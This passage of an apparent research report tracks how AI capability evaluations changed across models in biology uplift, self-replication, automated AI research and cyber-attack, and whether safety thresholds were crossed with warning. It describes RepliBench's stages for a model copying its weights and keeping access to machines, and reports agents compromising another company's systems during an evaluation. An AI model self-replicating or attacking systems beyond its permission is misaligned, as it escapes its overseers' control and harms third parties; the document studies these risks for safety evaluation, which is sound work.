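Anthropic's planning trials come closest to a series across models, although the company has changed both the participants and the tasks. In early 2025 it reported that Claude helped novices slightly, but that even their best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. In later trials, biologists with doctorates wrote a long virology protocol, and graders counted the critical failures in each one. The figure for the internet-only group comes from *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online reference page about the model, and the others come from *Section 2*.

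| Help available | Critical failures, on average | Model's VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 11.6 | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.6 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 | 48.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 | 57.4% |

Here, uplift and test scores changed roughly together. The VCT score hardly changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and the protocols got slightly worse. With Mythos Preview, the score rose by nine points and the number of failures fell by about a third. Three models are too few to establish a relationship, and the groups were so small that a few unusually good or bad participants could have changed the averages.

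None of the participants produced a complete protocol with any of these models. That is what one would expect even if the models were improving steadily. If critical failures occur independently and average λ per protocol, the chance of a protocol with none is

P(no failures) = e^(−λ)

which is about 0.1% at the Opus 4.6 average and 1.4% at the Mythos Preview average. Two more improvements of the same proportion would bring the average down to about 1.8 failures, and the chance of a complete protocol up to about 16%. Real participants differ in skill, so the best of them would probably succeed earlier than this calculation suggests. As with cyber ranges, counting the failures gives earlier warning than waiting for the first complete success.

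### Results from real laboratories

The evidence is much weaker when people have to do the experiments. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models on tasks resembling steps in virus research. They estimated that models made success 1.42 times as likely on a typical task, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore found no significant benefit overall, but it can't rule out that models more than doubled the novices' chances.

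*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson et al., 2025) tested ten novices who tried to get bacteria to produce a protein. Those with a model tended to do better, but ten people are too few to detect any but a very large effect. In both trials, wrong answers from the models sometimes held participants back, and many participants lacked the basic skills to use good advice.

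AISI has reported stronger results for novices. In its internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. AISI published no sample size or comparison with an internet-only group, so its report doesn't show how much the model contributed. The novices who consulted it most may also have been the most determined, which could explain some of their success.

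When Hong and colleagues ran their trial, o3 already outscored 94% of expert virologists on the VCT, but expert-level answers were not enough to make novices competent in a laboratory. Nobody has published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, so we don't know whether models now help novices more in the laboratory.

### Do the question sets measure the right thing?

In June 2025, Ho and Berg of Epoch AI argued in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that high scores on biology tests reveal little about weapons. They reviewed the published biological tests of eight developers. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. On most of the public sets, models scored below human experts in early 2023 but had since risen well above them. Several tests were close to saturation, the point at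 which scores are too high to separate models.

Ho and Berg mainly argue that these tests are informative only when models fail. A model that can't answer textbook biology questions is unlikely to be much help in making a weapon, but one that answers them all might or might not be very helpful, because the questions leave out much of that work. Some of the tests resemble a science quiz. In others, models must find errors that someone has deliberately put into a published protocol, although a real attacker could look up the correct version.

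Sceptics also point to obstacles that no written test can measure. Laboratory work requires manual skill that people acquire through practice, and making a weapon requires equipment and materials that are expensive and hard to obtain unnoticed. Developers often disclose too little about their planning trials to resolve the disagreement. In its trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set the level for significant additional risk at five times the internet-only group's score. That group scored 25%, so reaching that level would have required a score of 125%, and Anthropic did not explain whether the scale went that high.

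SecureBio answers that a test can capture practical knowledge if its makers design it to. Its *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that the VCT targets what researchers learn in lab meetings and hallway conversations, such as how to read an ambiguous image and decide what to try next. Ho and Berg largely accept this and consider the VCT much more informative than the other public tests. They also note that virologists do not seem to regard manual skill as a much bigger obstacle than other obstacles, and that many people already have access to a suitable laboratory.

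Despite their criticism, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. The tests did not provide strong evidence that models could help amateurs make weapons, but they made it hard to rule out.

The trial by Hong and colleagues, published eight months later, supports the objection for novices. It is less informative about trained biologists, who can already do the manual work and may be limited by the kind of knowledge the VCT measures. SecureBio has since moved in the direction the critics wanted. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, described a shift from testing whether models know biology to testing whether they meaningfully expand people's ability to do harm.

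### Knowledge rises everywhere, safeguards do not

Even a perfect knowledge test would not measure how much of a model's knowledge a malicious user could extract. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both knowledge and safeguards in 12 commercial models released between March 2023 and August 2026. It tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry. For safeguards, an AI agent pressed each model for hazardous information over several rounds of conversation, and a judge scored how well the model resisted, from 0 to 100. The table leaves out Kimi K3, the only model from its developer.

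| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 72.1% | 62.7% | 76.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 78.2% | 75.7% | 89.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.7% | 71.2% | 99.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.4% | 78.6% | 99.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.6% | 44.0% | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o | 68.9% | 67.2% | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.7% | 77.1% | 94.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.2% | 79.5% | 96.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.8% | 71.7% | 60.2 |
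| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.3% | 73.7% | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.6% | 74.3% | 73.3 |

In every family, the latest model scores higher than the earliest on both biology and chemistry knowledge, but scores sometimes fell from one model to the next. Claude's biology score fell by six points between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8, and its chemistry score fell by more than four between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. Both falls are several times the standard error that Jin and colleagues give, so sampling error probably doesn't explain them. Filters outside the model may be a better explanation. In the conversations that tested resistance, the three Opus models returned an empty reply in 68% to 79% of turns, apparently because such a filter had blocked the answer. If the same filter blocked some answers to the knowledge questions, the scores could fall without any loss of knowledge.

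The largest rise in biology is in the GPT series, which gained 18 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. The study didn't test any of the OpenAI models released between those two, so the rise could have been one jump or a series of small steps. Most of the questions concern background science, and only 304 are specific to hazards. On those 304, the models ranked in nearly the same order but scored up to 7.3 points lower, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro narrowly replaced GPT-5.5 in first place.

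Safeguards have developed much less evenly. Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have almost identical biology scores, but their resistance scores are 99.6 and 73.3. When models do give harmful answers, those answers have not become less usable. All 12 models scored between 69 and 78 out of 100 for usability, and the latest model in each family scored above the earliest. Three human experts gave marks about 18 points lower on average than the AI judge did, so these scores are better for ranking models than for measuring danger.

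### A climb with one large step

One step in the VCT scores looks like a jump. The best Claude or OpenAI score in the table rose by 4.5 points in the ten months from o3 (April 2025) to Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Mythos Preview then added nine points in two months. At the earlier pace, the best score would not have reached Mythos Preview's 57.4% until late 2027.

Mythos Preview's gain on VCT was still much smaller than its gain in cyber-attack. It produced about 90 times as many working Firefox exploits as Opus 4.6, but its VCT score was only 1.2 times as high. Opus 4.6 could already answer nearly half of the VCT questions, which was an obvious precursor to Mythos Preview's success. Part of the gain may also come from the test conditions, since the later update alone moved scores by three or four points. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in the same month, which is between the two models, and three later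 Claude models have scored about the same as Mythos Preview.

Scores for biology knowledge and troubleshooting have risen unevenly, and AISI and SecureBio found precursors at each stage they measured. The chemistry scores suggest the same pattern but come from fewer tests, and the expert ratings are too few to show a trend. There are also too few comparable results to tell whether models' help in a real laboratory is rising gradually, suddenly or at all.

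## How have scores for self-replication and automated AI research changed?

Evaluators can test self-replication and AI research entirely on computers, so these tests avoid the gap between written answers and laboratory work that makes biology scores hard to interpret. But nobody lets a model copy itself freely across the internet, so self-replication tests cover separate parts of the task in controlled environments. In AI research, one of Anthropic's thresholds concerns how fast models are improving, which no test of a single model can measure.

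### Self-replication

A model that could self-replicate would be much harder to shut down. AISI measures the necessary skills with RepliBench, a set of 20 tests covering four stages: obtaining computing power, obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), installing them on new machines, and keeping access to those machines. In one test the model has to buy computing power from a cloud provider, and in another it has to pass the identity checks that financial services require.

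AISI has followed 11 of these tests over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded in less than 5% of attempts, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded in more than 60%. The five best models of late summer 2025 were strongest at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access.

An average score of 60% can mislead readers about how close models are to replicating. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time at two stages and 30% at the other two. Its average is 60%, but if the stages are independent, its chance of completing all four is only about 7%. If it then reaches 90% at the two weak stages, its average rises by half, to 90%, while its chance of completing all four rises ninefold, to 66%. Scores for the late stages would show that change earlier than the average would.

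In December 2025, AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed at self-replication in real conditions, where they would have to complete the stages in order and undetected. The tests are simplified versions of the real tasks, and AISI had seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate unprompted. However, these results are over a year old, and agents have since become much better at long tasks, so current models may well score higher.

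### Why automated AI research is treated as dangerous

A model that is good at AI research poses an indirect danger because it could help build a better model, which would be even more useful for building the next one. If this loop shortens the doubling time of other abilities, there will also be less warning before models reach every other threshold, including those for biology and cyber-attack.

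The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research can begin long before models replace human researchers. METR (2026) made this point in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, but found the report's argument inadequate. The report did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. It also relied on a small staff survey, and its summary counted one missing answer as a negative one.

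### Scores on research tasks

The simplest way to measure research ability is to give models pieces of research work. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude Opus 4 made it run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026, which is roughly four doublings in 11 months. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026.

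According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic's most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate by August, which made the company less confident in its assessment of the risk.

OpenAI estimates how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks without human intervention. The figures below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), which covered the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

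| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. As with METR's time horizons, agents succeeded on shorter tasks first, but results from two dates aren't enough to tell whether the rise was steady.

Unlike a fixed test, this comparison depends on which tasks researchers give the agents, and those choices change as the agents improve. The success rate can rise without any gain in ability if researchers learn to avoid tasks that agents usually fail, and it can understate a gain if they start assigning harder work. An earlier edition, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), describes agents taking on increasingly complex tasks. This suggests that researchers are assigning harder work, but it doesn't rule out that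 they are also avoiding tasks that agents usually fail.

Success also varies widely by type of work. OpenAI estimated a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. In September the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which ideas to pursue.

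Those judgments are the hardest part to test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) lists choosing a new research direction as an example of work where success is slow to confirm. A model could therefore improve steadily on every research task in the table while researchers still make most of the difficult decisions.

### How much faster do researchers work?

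Researchers can also measure how much AI speeds people up. In a METR trial from early 2025, AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. METR began a larger trial that August, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the larger trial's results were unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too low. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to record how long each task took.

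METR has since tried a design in which every participant uses AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular purpose). METR randomly gave them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This pilot comes closer than most studies to comparing successive models' effects on research, but it covers one task with an easily measured result, and it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

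Companies' own figures are much higher. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain. In April, Anthropic staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast. By October, Anthropic staff in informal polls estimated that AI made them about 12 times as fast.

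Even a large speed-up for researchers produces a much smaller one in AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why with a simple model. AI improves through more computing power for training and through better algorithms, and only the algorithms arrive faster when researchers work faster. Testing new algorithms also takes computing power. If labour and computing power matter equally for finding them, a speed-up of L in labour speeds up algorithmic progress only by √L. Let r be the contribution of growing training compute to past progress, divided by the contribution of algorithms. Then

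overall speed-up = (√L + r) / (1 + r)

The table uses this formula with r = 1, so that both contributed equally. The first row assumes that coding was half of a researcher's job, so eight times as much code gives a labour speed-up of √8, or about 2.8.

| Basis for the labour figure | Labour | Algorithms | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight times as much code | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Staff estimate, April 2026 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
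| Needed to double overall progress | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Staff polls, October 2026 | 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

Reports of a 12-fold gain for researchers and a twofold gain for the company's models are consistent. Cotra estimates that a doubling requires a labour speed-up of roughly four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The model's agreement with the staff polls is only weak support for it, since the polls were emoji votes on Slack and METR treated them as very loose evidence.

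### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The broadest measure is how fast a developer's models are improving overall, rather than on individual tasks. METR spent 11 weeks examining this at Anthropic from August to October 2026. It interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, but did not test those models itself. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR took no payment, but it receives free use of models from companies it works with.

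Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that the team would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3, rather than 2. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the analysis.

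| Analysis of the AECI | Recent rate compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it understates the total uncertainty. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

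METR also estimated that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed on the figure, with one employee saying that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

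Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company did so to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment about why progress sped up, because the public scores can show only that it did.

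A plausible alternative explanation for the public part of the evidence is that Anthropic's acceleration is simply the delayed effect of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's running page of comments, points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor.

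This explanation is consistent with METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025, but not with its view that AI had become the main cause a year later. A delayed change in training methods should steepen the trend in scores once, while a loop in which AI improves AI could keep steepening it. One year of scores is not enough to distinguish the two explanations, especially when the newest models belong to a larger and more expensive family.

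### A threshold for the rate of progress

Anthropic's safety policy calls the relevant threshold "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, Anthropic crosses it when the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI is plausibly the cause rather than growth in computing power or other resources.

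In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

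In early November, Anthropic wrote in its share-offering prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November, and Cotra argued the next day that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Progress was about twice as fast as before, and METR attributed most of the speedup to AI, so both conditions seemed to hold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

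Anthropic then changed its position. Zinner reported that on 10 November the company amended its prospectus again to announce that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic assessed that this model had not met the threshold, but described that assessment as uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected as well as observed progress.

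The announcement settles what Anthropic's policy requires, but whether the pace of progress had doubled remains uncertain. The estimate of 1.9 is so close to two that small choices in the analysis could put it on either side. The choice of baseline matters most, because if Anthropic's models improved unusually slowly before late 2025, a return to its competitors' pace could look like a sharp acceleration. Cotra's conclusion is reasonable given METR's main figures, but the estimate of 1.4 from all developers' models would put progress well below the threshold.

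### Why recognition comes late

A developer can compare a model's score on virology questions with a fixed threshold on the day of the test. But measuring a rate of progress requires at least two scores from different times, and usually several more, because each score is uncertain. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's graph, gives the recent AECI trend as 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier rate, the earlier rate was about 15 points a year, and the gap between the old and new trends grows by only about 1.1 points a month.

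After three months, a new model would be about 3.4 points above the old trend. If ordinary models often land three points above or below the trend, nobody could tell yet whether the rate had changed or the developer had built an unusually good model. A one-time jump would also be hard to distinguish from a change in rate. When dprkay allowed for a jump with the first Mythos model, the data fitted quite well with a later rate only 1.63 times the earlier one, which is below the threshold. Only later models can show whether the gap keeps growing.

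Estimates rose as more models arrived. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traced them from at least 1.5 in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card to about 1.7 in a later system card and 1.9 in METR's assessment, all within about six weeks. Scores from released models alone were still consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview. The unreleased models made a lasting change seem more likely, and METR and Anthropic could see that evidence before the public could.

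Finding the cause of an acceleration takes even longer. A new model has to spread through the company before it can affect research, and that research has to produce a better model before the effect appears in any score. The company may also hire more people, adopt new training methods and add computing power during the same months. The acceleration at Anthropic began around October 2025, but AI was probably not its main cause at first, so it is unclear when the company first met both conditions. METR says the mid-July models may already have crossed the threshold. If they did, Anthropic's announcement came nearly four months later.

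Developers can shorten the delay by counting expected progress, because they don't have to wait for the full set of scores. The result then depends on how accurate the forecast is, and forecasts for 2026 were too low. Mowshowitz noted that Greenblatt, who follows these trends closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year.

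## Has any safety threshold been crossed without signs in earlier models?

Most thresholds, unlike Anthropic's threshold for AI research, concern what a single model can do. Once a developer declares that a model has crossed one, anyone can check whether the previous model showed signs of that capability.

### The crossings that developers have declared

The table lists the best-documented cases. "Precaution" marks a crossing that the developer declared only because it could not rule one out. The last column lists the kinds of precursor present.

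| Model | Threshold | Grounds | Earlier results | Advance notice | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making or using weapons such as biological ones | Precaution | Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices slightly | 3 months | Same test, forecast |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think, 2025 | Alerts set below Google DeepMind's levels for cyber-attack and for weapons | Alert, not a crossing | | The alert is the notice | |
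| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High: meaningful help to a novice in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Precaution | o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on written questions | 5 months | Easier tests, forecast |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High: automates operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of relevant flaws | Precaution | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% of capture-the-flag tasks | 2 months | Easier tests, forecast |
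| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical: exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal, without people | Demonstrated ability | GPT-5.6 Sol had lower scores on the same tests | 4 weeks before release | Same tests, easier tests |
| Anthropic's newest models, November 2026 | AI progress at twice its earlier pace | Observed and expected pace | Estimates of 1.5, then 1.7 times | Days | Same measure |

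Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which includes tighter security against theft of the model and filters for questions about weapons. Anthropic had ruled out significant help with a weapon for every earlier model. It could not rule this out for Opus 4, though it had not established that Opus 4 could give such help. In Anthropic's planning trial, people with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet. People with Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released the same day under its ordinary protections, scored 1.7 times as high. In February, the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet had given a "substantial probability" that Anthropic's next model would need ASL-3. That forecast was about one model, so it could easily have been wrong.

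OpenAI's warnings about biology were vaguer on timing. In February 2025, the company wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI later said that in June it had described the safeguards it was preparing as its models approached the High threshold. A month later, it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and operates software for its user, as High, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice create such a threat.

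The main early sign in cyber-attack was a steep rise in scores on capture-the-flag tasks. GPT-5 solved 27% of OpenAI's set in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% in November. In December, OpenAI announced that it would plan as though each new model might reach its High threshold. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.2-Codex, released that month, did not reach it. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cyber.

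Google DeepMind's framework sets an alert threshold for each Critical Capability Level, as an early sign that a model should reach some time before the level. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber-attack in the first half of 2025, and Google DeepMind thought a revised model might reach the full level within months. Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, also reached the alert threshold but not the full level. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for weapons in August 2025. The system worked as intended in these cases, though an alert gives little indication of how much time is left before a model reaches the full level.

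The precautionary crossings are weaker evidence for a gradual rise than they look. Developers declare a precautionary crossing when scores come worryingly close to the threshold, so one can hardly happen without earlier signs. The forecasts weren't independent of the outcomes, because the company that predicted each crossing also decided when to declare it. Nobody knows whether or when Claude Opus 4's successors or OpenAI's later models gained the abilities that the thresholds describe. A better test is a crossing that a developer declares because a model has demonstrated the ability, and GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example.

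### GPT-6 Astra reaches "Critical"

Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, came out in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated it High for cyber-attack and biology, and below High for AI self-improvement. On 6 August, after a few days of internal tests on Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model. It announced this the next day and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that the company was delaying the release.

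On 1 September, OpenAI went further and said that Astra met the threshold. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. It released the model on 3 September, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described the new safeguards, which included monitoring for harmful actions by the model itself. The version for ordinary users refuses advanced tasks such as writing exploits.

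Testing therefore found the dangerous level four weeks before release, and the finding changed what the company did. The warning was less useful for development, because a Critical model needs safeguards at that stage too, and OpenAI reached its conclusion when staff were already working with Astra.

Outside testers only partly confirmed the rating. The security firm Irregular tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model found and exploited several unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. OpenAI's own experts, however, had seen Astra take over a hardened browser and gain full control of a hardened operating system. The findings may differ because Irregular and OpenAI count different targets as hardened. Both of OpenAI's conditions for Critical use that word.

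### How far Astra was ahead of Sol

The size of the step depends heavily on the test. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the scores on ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SRE-Bench. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. Irregular ran the other two tests, CyScenarioBench and FrontierCyber. FrontierCyber has 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware, with no deliberately planted flaws.

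The last column shows how much the odds of success rose, where the odds are the success rate divided by the failure rate. If p is Sol's rate and q is Astra's, the rise is

[q / (1 − q)] ÷ [p / (1 − p)]

This makes tests with different starting points easier to compare than a gain in percentage points does.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Rise in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% | 1.7 times |
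| FrontierCyber | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) | 3.5 times |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 3.9 times |
| SRE-Bench | 55.9% | 88.0% | 5.8 times |
| ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% | 11 times |
| ExploitBench, original | 78.5% | 100% | Cannot be measured |

Sol scored 78.5% on the original ExploitBench, so Astra's success there looks like the last step in a gradual improvement. OpenAI worried that the models had seen older flaws in their training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that researchers had disclosed more recently. Sol scored close to zero on that version. Different scoring methods may explain part of the gap between Sol's results. The original test divides an exploit into stages, while OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of reaching a late stage, at which the attacker can run any code. But if memory also helped Sol on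 the original test, its score there overstated how close it was to building exploits for unfamiliar flaws.

Astra made a large gain on FrontierCyber, but its score is still well below the maximum. Irregular groups the challenges into four bands by predicted difficulty, and Astra improved in three of them.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
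| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

If an ability spreads from easier tasks to harder ones, evaluators should be able to track it through the difficulty bands, but the difficulty predictions were not good enough for that. Sol did about equally well on easy, medium and hard challenges, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. Sol failed 86% of the easy challenges, which gave little reason to expect that its successor would solve 39% of the hard ones. Astra's improvement did not extend to the most difficult challenges, as it solved none in the Elite band.

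A later change to the test also affected Sol's score. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges, or about 10%, when Irregular first tested it. Its success rate on the larger set was 15%. Comparing Astra's result with Sol's original one would make the gain in success rate appear to be nearly four times instead of 2.5 times.

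### What models could do before Astra

Earlier models had shown signs of Astra's abilities on most of these tests. In February, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 1.7% of ExploitGym's flaws, and in April Mythos Preview succeeded on about 17%. Sol reached 30.3% in July and Astra 42.4% in September. The testers may have used different tools and budgets, but the trend in these scores would have given a reasonable idea of the next model's score. It would not have shown that the next model would also meet the Critical threshold, because nobody had set an ExploitGym score that corresponded to that threshold.

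Earlier models had also done some of what the threshold describes. Sol found and exploited previously unknown flaws in mobile devices and database software, and Irregular reported that GPT-5.5 had also identified the most severe of them. In one test, Sol identified a flaw that developers had just repaired in a program but whose repair they had not yet released, and it had a working exploit within about five hours. These successes meet only part of the first condition for Critical, which requires a model to find and exploit such flaws across many hardened systems.

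The Hugging Face breach was an earlier warning sign that was not reflected in any score. OpenAI's agents compromised another company's systems during an evaluation, and Astra was not involved. Models below the Critical threshold had therefore already carried out a real attack, though not necessarily on a hardened target.

OpenAI's models improved unevenly. Irregular judged Sol to be only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5, which had come out about three months earlier. Both models had solved all 22 of Irregular's medium and hard single-objective tasks at least once, with similar average success rates. Eight weeks after Sol's system card appeared, Astra more than doubled Sol's score on both FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench. A forecast based on GPT-5.5 and Sol would have predicted another small improvement.

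The jump looks smaller when the comparison includes other developers. Claude Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of CyScenarioBench runs in June, so Astra beat the previous best score by about 22 percentage points, compared with 32 over Sol. The set of scenarios has changed since then, so the comparison is approximate, but part of OpenAI's gain was catching up with a competitor.

Sol probably lacked Astra's abilities, rather than having them and refusing to use them. OpenAI also made GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for approved defenders that answered 95% of requests about advanced security work, compared with 1.5% for Sol. Even that version reached only High, according to Axios. Irregular and AISI also tested Sol without the cyber protections OpenAI uses for public release.

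### Zero Energy

The best candidate for an ability that appeared without earlier signs is a result from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The designers of AISI's earlier ranges planted a weak route for the model to find. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a technical report by AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, describes Zero Energy as a test of whether a model can find its own route through a network that experts have reviewed for weaknesses.

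The improvement was abrupt. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs, and an unrelated technical fault stopped a twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, completed 12.

AISI, which had spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, did not expect a model to beat it so soon. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI knows more about models' cyber skills than almost anyone outside the AI companies, so its surprise is meaningful evidence that experts cannot reliably predict such abilities. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network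 on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that AISI had also raised its forecasts several times during the year.

#### Could luck explain the gap?

Small samples don't explain this jump, though they do explain some other reported ones. Suppose Sol had made only three attempts. If it were as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and the two models had three failures and 11 successes between them, Sol would get all three failures by chance about once in 364 times. More attempts by Sol would make luck even less plausible.

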